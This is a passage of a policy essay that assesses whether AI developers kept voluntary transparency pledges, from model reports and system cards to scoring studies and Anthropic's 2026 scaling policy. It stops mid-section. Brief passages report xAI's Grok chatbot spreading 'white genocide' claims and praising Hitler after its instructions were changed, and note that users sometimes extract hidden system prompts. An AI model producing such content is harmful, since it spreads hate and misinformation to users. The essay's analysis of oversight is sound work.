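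Meta changed course again in August. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that the greatest danger from AI is that one government or company will control too much of it. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, and said that a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in the coming weeks, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes the essay's central sentence: "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". Zuckerberg thus conceded that Meta had stopped, and he didn't promise to release every model. He explained the timing by saying that the new division was now up and running. This suggests that reorganisation played some part in the interruption, whereas the 2025 letter had cited safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered, or whether Meta also wanted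 to keep a stronger model from its competitors for a while.

Meta released the larger model's weights on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The release took a little over nine weeks, which is long for "coming weeks" but not long enough to call the promise broken. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, since other people can modify it and run it without Meta's controls, and said it had passed the company's release criteria (both points are from Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, 2026). The open model therefore differs slightly from the one Meta serves to its own users, and findings about the open model may not apply to the other.

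Meta describes the release as the most capable open-weight model from an American company. عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) notes that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its own services. The 2024 sentence doesn't rule out giving away some good models and keeping the strongest, as Meta does in late 2026, but I doubt many of the developers who cheered that sentence would have described the deal that way.

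### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's promise was firmer than anything in Zuckerberg's essay. In the 2023 White House commitments, the company had agreed to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". It had also signed the Seoul commitments.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. Google had introduced it as its most intelligent model, and it went straight to the top of a popular public ranking. Google could therefore hardly argue that the 2023 commitments didn't apply because the model fell short of the industry's frontier.

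Google instead relied on the label "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, used it in early April when she told TechCrunch that Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and publish a model card when it became generally available. She added that Google had already done its safety testing. A few days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to everyone who used the free Gemini app.

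The 2023 promise is about public releases, and a model that anyone can use for free is public, whatever its maker calls it. Waiting to publish a report has some merit, because a test version may change before the final release and the report could soon be out of date. But Google had finished its tests, so it could have published a preliminary report and corrected it later.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller account late that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They argued that Google's obligations still applied to a publicly accessible model even if it called the model experimental, and asked it to define deployment as most people would. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including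 those from Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model. It also told TIME that the British government's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

The parliamentarians probably chose the weaker document for their complaint. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they carry out their frameworks but sets no date for a report on any particular model. The 2023 text fits better because it requires a report on each significant release, but it has no deadline either. Google could therefore say that it had published the report, only later than people wanted. A critic can answer that a safety report is mainly useful while people are deciding whether to use a model, so a month's delay defeats much of its purpose. That is a good reason to call the report late, but it doesn't quite prove a breach.

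Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, even though it called the release a "preview". Calling a release a preview therefore need not delay these documents. This one case doesn't establish that Google has published promptly since then, or that the letter influenced the timing.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI signed the same commitment as Google in 2023. It released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it.

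OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model was probably sound under the 2023 commitments. The company already had stronger reasoning models, and it released another, o3, two days after GPT-4.1. Its other relevant promise, to release information about tests for "major deployments", was in the edition of the Preparedness Framework that it published on 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out.

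The explanation is less convincing when compared with OpenAI's past practice. In February 2025 the company published a system card for GPT-4.5, and in the card's first edition it said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model either. Evidently OpenAI did not think then that only frontier models needed cards. Customers who went by the company's practice rather than the scope of its commitments had good reason to expect a card for GPT-4.1.

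Without a system card for GPT-4.1, outsiders also lost the usual way of finding out what OpenAI's own safety staff had concluded. In an account of its voluntary commitments written for the Paris summit two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described how its Safety Advisory Group evaluates risk levels and how a board committee can delay a major release. Outsiders couldn't tell whether either body had considered GPT-4.1.

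In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety results for its models, which included GPT-4.1's scores on measures such as refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests, introduced no new ways of interacting with it, and was not more intelligent than o3. These are fair reasons for a shorter report, but OpenAI could have given them in a short report on the day it released the model.

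OpenAI went back to publishing cards with its main releases, including GPT-5 in August 2025. The omission therefore looks like a gap in a custom, not the end of it. (A later dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned what OpenAI owed under Californian law.)

### Grok's system prompts

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, "starting now", and said the public would be able to review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

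The first sentence describes a practice that was just beginning. The second is a commitment, and the word "every" makes it unusually easy to test. If xAI changes a prompt without updating the public copy, it has broken the commitment.

When Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler in July, the public copy of its prompt quickly helped outsiders look for an explanation. They could see that xAI had recently told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and that xAI deleted the line afterwards.

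But that was only part of the explanation. In its apology, xAI blamed a change to other code that fed instructions to the bot, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Readers can learn little from a published prompt about instructions that reach a model by another route, so a company could keep its public file up to date and still leave out an important instruction.

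It is uncertain whether xAI still keeps its public copy of Grok's prompt current in late 2026. GitHub records the date of each edit, but if the last edit is old, xAI may have stopped publishing its changes or may not have made any. A recent date isn't conclusive either, since xAI could publish the prompt for one version of Grok and not for another. To find out, someone would have to get the prompt out of the running chatbot, which users sometimes manage with clever questions, and compare it with the public file.

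### The text that Anthropic removed

In early 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a passage about the 2023 White House commitments, including those on sharing information and researching bias. Anthropic had not announced the removal. Donald Trump had returned to office in January and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so some people suspected that Anthropic was dropping commitments that had become politically inconvenient.

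Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments. It said that it still described its actions under them elsewhere in its online transparency centre, and that it would add a section linking those actions to the commitments to prevent further confusion.

Anthropic made the commitments to the government, and the White House published them, so Anthropic could not have ended them by editing its own site, and it did not claim to have done so. It removed only a small disclosure about them. The removal still mattered, because customers would look on a company's website to find out what it has promised, and few of them check old copies of web pages. If the Midas Project had not been watching, the passage might have stayed down without any explanation.

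The evidence can't settle why Anthropic removed it. A clumsy reorganisation of the website and a trial withdrawal that the company abandoned when someone noticed would have looked the same from outside. The public reaffirmation does narrow Anthropic's options, since it would now find it hard to claim that the commitments had quietly expired in early 2025. (The change to its safety policy in February 2026 was a separate and much larger matter.)

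### Disclosures that lasted

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, when Alex Albert, an employee, wrote on X that the company was "going to log changes" to the default prompts on its website and mobile apps. His post stated only an intention, and it is doubtful whether he had the authority to commit the company, but the practice has continued.

The published prompts have gaps. They don't cover the instructions that other businesses write when they build on Claude, which are not Anthropic's to publish. More importantly, when Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the published prompts lacked the long instructions on using tools such as web search, which people had extracted from the model. Anthropic had said it would log the default prompts, so a reader could reasonably have expected the whole text.

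System cards have lasted too. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading American developers now usually publish a similar document with each major model, though the name varies. Some have been late. OpenAI launched its research assistant, deep research, on 2 February 2025 but didn't publish the card until 25 February, when it was extending access to more customers. The documents have generally become longer, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages.

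The survival of these disclosures seems to owe more to how little work they took and how little they gave away than to firm wording. Anthropic had promised to publish its prompts only in a casual post, while Google was late with a report that it had formally promised to a president. A company that has already written a system prompt can publish it in minutes, and gives away little by doing so because users often extract prompts anyway. Open weights, by contrast, give competitors a finished product, and Meta withheld them from its new flagship when it was trying to catch up with its rivals.

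The chance that someone will notice a broken promise also seems to matter. Journalists asked for the missing reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 within days of each launch. No similar event prompts anyone to ask which third parties OpenAI consulted about GPT-4's technical details. Published prompts are somewhere in between, because a change missing from the published version becomes obvious only when someone extracts the real prompt or the chatbot behaves strangely.

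A less flattering explanation is that system cards have lasted because companies decide what goes into them. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and the mixture of its training data. In 2023, it published a long system card for GPT-4 but withheld the same details about that model. Measured by the number of documents, OpenAI had become more transparent, but it gave researchers less of the information they would need to reproduce its work.

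These explanations are tentative. The cases are few, and most are ones that attracted attention, so failures are probably overrepresented. The companies also differ in ways other than what they chose to disclose. Anthropic, for example, sells itself partly on safety and might have kept publishing even much more burdensome disclosures. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish reports when they release new frontier models, so a system card from 2026, unlike one from 2024, may show only that a company obeys the law rather than that it discloses voluntarily.

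The table sorts each case by what the company committed to do, so people may have had reason to be disappointed even in cases marked "Never promised".

| Disclosure | Verdict | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research papers (2015 and 2018) | Never promised: it undertook to encourage publication, then forecast less of it | Whether it still encourages staff to publish as strongly |
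| OpenAI's patents (2015) | Kept, if a pledge of defensive use counts as sharing | What the founders meant by "shared" |
| GPT-4's technical details for third parties (2023) | Never promised: a stated plan | Whether OpenAI carried out the plan |
| Meta's open weights (2024) | Withdrawn in part by the 2025 letter, then partly resumed | Whether the 2024 sentence was definite enough to withdraw |
| Open version of Muse Spark (August 2026) | Kept, in a little over nine weeks | Whether Meta will open later flagships |
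| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Late | Whether a promise without a deadline requires a report at launch |
| System card for GPT-4.1 (2025) | Never promised, on the likelier reading; a lapse from OpenAI's custom | Whether the model was "significant" and within scope |
| Grok's system prompts (2025) | Kept at first | Whether the promise has since lapsed |
| Anthropic's text on the 2023 commitments (2025) | Lapsed, though Anthropic reaffirmed the commitments | Why Anthropic removed the text |
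| Claude's system prompts (since 2024) | Kept, with gaps: a stated intention | How much the published text omits |
| System cards for major models (since 2023) | Mostly kept, sometimes late | How many would have appeared in 2026 without a legal duty |

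## How often voluntary pledges are kept

News stories can't show how common missing system cards are, because they tend to cover a card only when it is missing. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers have to choose a list of companies beforehand and ask the same questions about each. Several groups have done this since 2023, and most companies did not score well. But most of these studies measure how much a company has published, and companies had promised to publish only some of what is measured.

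### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. They used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. A company got a 1 if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreement.

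The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, and they averaged 74%. The other ten averaged 41%. Joining the association may have encouraged its members to keep their promises, but their higher scores could also reflect their size, since large developers have plenty of staff to write reports.

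Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The study's results table shows 23% because it gives full marks to Palantir, which the text lists among the zeros.) Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many got full marks because they don't make models that generate either. Anthropic, for instance, got four points although its models can't produce images or audio. Excluding this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

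The sixth commitment, on public reports, matters most for transparency. Companies averaged 64% on it, with scores ranging from 100% for Anthropic to 14% for Apple. The average looks less impressive when broken down by the seven topics the reports were supposed to cover.

| Subject of the report | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
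| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. On the last three subjects, where an honest report might deter customers, they earned 17 of 48 possible points (35%). Amazon, for example, wrote that people inside and outside the company had tried to make its model misbehave, but it did not publish the results. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got points for both safety evaluations and adversarial testing.

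Even a perfect score on this commitment doesn't show that a company kept it. The companies promised a report for every significant new release within scope, but Wang and colleagues looked only at each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. A company could have earned a perfect score with one thorough report, even if it had published nothing about its previous two models. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 came a few months too late to affect the scores.

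Some of the promises were also so vague that the two scorers disagreed about them. Before discussion, they gave the same answer in only 76% of cases. Meta got a point for "protecting children" because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Other researchers could reasonably have withheld that point.

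### Missing evidence and broken promises

A score of zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the 53% average does not show that companies broke almost half of their promises. Only the sixth of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights very well without disclosing how, and score zero for security without breaking its commitment.

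The scores depend heavily on how many companies publish evidence that they kept a promise. Suppose 60 of 100 companies keep a promise, and none of the other 40 falsely claims to. If half of the 60 publish evidence, researchers will award 30 ones and 70 zeros, and 30 of the zeros (43%) will go to companies that kept the promise. If 90% of the 60 publish evidence, researchers will award 54 ones and 46 zeros, and only 6 of the zeros (13%) will go to companies that kept it. The average score rises from 30% to 54%, although the same number of companies keep the promise in both cases.

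A score of zero is much stronger evidence of a broken promise when the company promised to publish something. If nobody can find a company's safety evaluations, the company either didn't publish them or put them where readers were unlikely to look. But proving a breach still requires showing that the company released a model the pledge covers. Some of the September signatories mostly don't develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

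Researchers also overlook documents that do exist. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on 100 disclosure indicators, gives some idea of how often. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), researchers searched for information about six companies and had an AI agent do the same search. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on 8. The researchers then sent all 13 companies in the index their draft scores. The companies replied with corrections, clarifications and some new disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

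The index also suggests that some companies scored zero for model-weight security more because they hadn't disclosed their measures than because they had neglected security. Wang and colleagues found some public evidence of security measures at only five of their 16 companies. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 disclosed how they prevent theft of their weights, partly because the index had prompted some of them to. The two samples overlap only partly, and a company might have introduced its measures in the meantime. Still, many companies could evidently disclose something about their security without helping thieves.

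Scores for how well AI companies keep their voluntary pledges can be wrong, because researchers mostly accept what companies say about themselves. A company that exaggerates its testing can score higher than one that tests carefully and describes its work modestly.

### The transparency index since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best evidence on whether companies have become more or less open. It covers 100 kinds of information about each company's flagship model, including the sources of its training data, its water use and the company's protections for whistleblowers. A company gets one point for each kind it discloses.

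| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that the researchers gathered the information for the first edition themselves, told the companies their results before publication and responded to their feedback. Meta's Llama 2 scored highest and Amazon's model scored lowest, at 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and these reports could include facts the companies had never published. The companies disclosed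 something new on about 17 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) announced the 2025 results. The December 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. Transparency probably did decline at some companies, but the fall in the average exaggerates the decline.

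One reason is that the researchers made several indicators stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. The researchers relaxed other indicators, for example by asking for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. Because only nine indicators stayed the same, the difference between 58 and 41 does not measure a loss of transparency.

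The researchers also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies that returned from 2024 averaged 49, so the newcomers lowered the overall average by about eight points.

The share of companies that agreed to write a report when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they know where their documents are. The drop in participation is a small loss of transparency, though the companies had not promised to keep answering researchers' questions.

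The ranking is more informative than the average, because all the companies were scored on the same new indicators. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023. In 2025 Meta came last and OpenAI second to last. Between 2024 and 2025 Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each, which might reflect only stricter marking. OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29. Stanford HAI notes that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. Meta released the model's weights, but that earns only one of the 100 points.

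By contrast, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Yet it stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, all of which it had reported in 2024. These omissions are better evidence of reduced disclosure than a lower total would be, because the company had already shown that it could provide this information.

Few of the 100 indicators concern anything that companies promised. No company in the White House agreement promised to publish its water use or the organisation chart of its research teams, for example. The indicator closest to the sixth commitment is whether a company tested its model's risks before release and published the results on release. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) met this standard for risks. Of the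 six companies that had signed the White House commitments, three met it.

A late report, like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, would fail this indicator without clearly breaking the promise. Even so, four out of 13 companies is nearly the same proportion as the five out of 16 that Wang and colleagues credited with reporting safety evaluations. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the two studies used similar methods and had two researchers in common, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani.

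Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a public ranking can deter companies from publishing very little, but it won't persuade them to publish much more than their rivals.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

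The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It also grades AI companies, most recently in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, and on these the companies received the following grades:

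- Anthropic: B+
- OpenAI and Google DeepMind: B−
- Meta: D+
- Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and xAI: D
- DeepSeek and Mistral: D−

Eight of the nine companies did better on information sharing than overall, and Meta did equally well on both. So the reviewers thought most companies were better at telling people about their safety work than at doing it.

The Future of Life Institute's most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Those pledges concerned conduct, but on transparency the institute found that the same four companies and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent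 audits and a clear account of who makes decisions.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Their views probably affected how severely they graded the companies, but matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Still, a reviewer with a different outlook might have called some of the changes reasonable revisions.

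Outsiders can't check the grades in the same way. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages. It sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. All four finished in the bottom five. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to report may have seen no point in replying.

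Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for safeguards but weaker for information sharing, because a company that gives away its weights can still publish its safety tests, which would help its customers choose those controls.

The institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, while the company scored no more than 46 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index. These results are compatible because the two assessments use different questions, and a company can be fairly open about how its model behaves but very secretive about how it made the model. The institute's reviewers praised Anthropic for publishing its system prompts and the rules it wants its models to follow. The index includes 34 questions about the data, computing power and other resources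 behind a model, and Anthropic scored at most three points on them.

### What companies report when someone asks

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments, including one to be transparent with the public about their policies. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which checked what the companies had reported.

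The companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 for anything they had not already reported, and 12 replied. Only six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times.

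Companies seem to have been more willing to answer a powerful senator than to update a website, which fits the idea that commitments work better while officials are watching. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company that had written to Warner in May might have thought it had nothing to add when the later requests came.

Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. This figure measures only what companies reported, because the Brennan Center accepted their answers without checking them. Some of the answers would have been hard to check. The social network X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't name anything they had done. Google, by contrast, told him how much it had given to a fund for fact-checkers, which someone could verify.

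The accord did not specify what a progress report should contain or assign anyone to audit it. A company that ignored all three requests therefore broke no reporting rule, although it did little to honour its general promise of transparency.

Partnership on AI, in the 2026 review of 13 organisations described earlier, compared them with recommended practices instead of promises. It found that the leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing information about how people use their models. Their progress on research into effects on society and on summaries of user feedback was only moderate, as it was on incident reports. (Its summary has two tables, which disagree about whether the rest of the field made limited or moderate progress on usage information.)

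Partnership on AI's assessment is more favorable than that of Wan and colleagues, who found a few months earlier that companies scored an average of 25% on usage data. The results differ largely because Partnership on AI assessed the leaders separately. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot, while six of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Google, earned no points for usage data.

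### Evidence from other industries

AI companies have made these pledges only since 2023, and there are few signatories to study. Other industries have a longer record, though their promises were mostly about conduct rather than transparency.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025) examined what happened to corporate targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Most of the companies reported meeting their targets. Some admitted failure, but more stopped mentioning their targets, so outsiders never learned the result. Companies had received favourable coverage when they announced the targets, but the press paid little attention to the failures and investors hardly reacted to them.

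Lapsed emissions targets are the closest parallel to a lapse in AI disclosure, and a rather discouraging one. An emissions target has a number and a final year, so anyone who remembers it knows when to ask about it. Many AI pledges have neither, so a company could let them lapse unnoticed even more easily.

The success rate for emissions targets is a poor guide to how often AI companies will keep their promises. A manufacturer may have to rebuild a factory to cut its emissions, whereas an AI developer can, at little expense, publish the results of a test it has already run. The pandemic also reduced many companies' emissions in 2020, which probably helped some of them meet targets they would otherwise have missed.

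King and Lenox (2000) tested whether companies that make a pledge behave differently from those that don't. They studied Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories have to report to the government. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. They concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from a programme's good reputation without following its principles.

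None of the AI studies is as well designed as this. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they could not tell whether a company published its tests because of the commitments or would have published them anyway. They recommend that future signatories explain what they changed after signing.

In the 2025 transparency index, the six companies that had signed the White House commitments averaged about 48 points, compared with about 35 for the seven that hadn't signed. But IBM accounts for most of the difference, and without it the signatories averaged about 38. Writer and AI21 Labs, which finished just behind IBM, had not signed. The non-signatories also include Chinese and French companies with different governments and customers. This crude comparison of so few companies gives little support to the idea that signing made companies more open, but it doesn't refute it.

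Responsible Care resembles the AI pledges in that an industry under public suspicion wrote general principles for itself and, in the early years, nobody punished members who ignored them. But King and Lenox could measure pollution with figures that the law required both members and non-members to report. Researchers who study AI companies mostly depend on those companies for evidence, so they would find it much harder to detect one that was only pretending to comply. King and Lenox's study is good evidence that a pledge without penalties can fail to change conduct, but it can't show how often AI companies will fail to publish what they promised.

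Social media companies are a closer comparison in one respect, because they withdrew information. For years Twitter let academics collect large numbers of posts for free, which they used to study things such as false news and election campaigns. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it ended free access and set prices that many universities could not afford. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered a replacement, but many news organisations could not use it.

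Twitter and Meta had given researchers access to data mainly by custom, so ending it did not necessarily break a pledge. Researchers still lost projects they had spent years planning. At Twitter, access had depended partly on who owned the company. Journalists had repeatedly used Meta's CrowdTangle tool for stories that embarrassed the company, which probably made Meta less willing to maintain it.

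These are two well-known closures, not a representative sample, so they don't show how often companies withdraw data. They are most relevant to AI developers that let outside researchers study a model through the developer's own servers, since the developer can end that access in a day. They are less relevant to system cards, because readers can keep copies of published cards even if the company never publishes another.

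## Should a developer bind itself? The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 policy

Twitter and Meta mostly closed access that they had never promised to keep open, but Anthropic withdrew one of the firmest promises any AI developer had made. Until February 2026, it was committed to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped that commitment and, on the same day, promised to publish regular assessments of the risks from its models. This replaced a promise about conduct with promises mostly about disclosure, so people who disagree about the change also disagree about what a transparency promise is worth.

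### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and linked each level to dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research organisation, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined.

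The promise was worded just as firmly two years later. The first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Both versions let Anthropic loosen its rules in some circumstances. The 2023 version allowed this in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI recklessly. A broader exception, in a footnote to version 2, let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The board could also change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body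 that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic used this general power several times before 2026. Its web page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways it fell short of the first version, including finishing one round of tests three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That May, shortly before it first applied ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic published these revisions and gave reasons for them, but a reader who knew only the policy's first sentence would not have realised how much the rules had changed.

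### What Anthropic gave up and what it added

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, it recommends that a developer whose models could automate the work of top research teams be able to make a strong case that even state-backed thieves couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

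Anthropic did retain two promises to delay "highly capable" models, and both promises depend on competitors. The term at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
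- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can.

If one careless competitor is close behind, the first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because not all competitors are careful. Anthropic therefore has no duty to pause in the situation that worries people most. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

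Anthropic made this change using its general power to revise the policy instead of the competitor exit in version 2, which had conditions that the general power lacked. It wrote that a situation where careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead had not yet occurred but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest safety standards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

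Anthropic added three kinds of disclosure. It would publish Risk Reports on its models, ask outsiders to review some of the reports, and publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work. It called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it would grade its progress openly.

### Which disclosure terms are promises

The table sorts the main disclosure terms in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version.

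| What Anthropic wrote that it would do | Kind of statement | What Anthropic decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Commitment | How much detail to give |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Commitment | Whether it has a model like that |
| Disclose that each redaction exists | Commitment | What to redact |
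| Keep redactions few and briefly justify them | Intention ("aim to") | How hard to try |
| Get an outside review of any heavily redacted report that covers highly capable models | Commitment | Whether a model is highly capable |
| Get outside reviews of other reports | Intention ("work toward"), unless the trust requests one | When to start |
| Publish a Roadmap and report whether it met the goals | Commitment | Which goals to set |
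| Meet those goals | Intention | Whether to change them |
| Publish any new version of the policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect | Commitment | Whether to give notice |

Most of the important terms are commitments, so it's too harsh to call the new policy a list of hopes. Anthropic appears to have kept to its Risk Report schedule so far, publishing one in February and another in August. However, it can change any of these terms without advance notice, since it only has to publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

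Anthropic made an unusual promise that when it describes a current safeguard in a Risk Report, it will either keep its practice in line with the description or report significant changes, usually in a later Risk Report. A bank that reads about Anthropic's monitoring of its models therefore can't count on the monitoring to continue, but Anthropic would have to report a significant change, though perhaps not for six months.

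### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, and some of the changes affected what it discloses.

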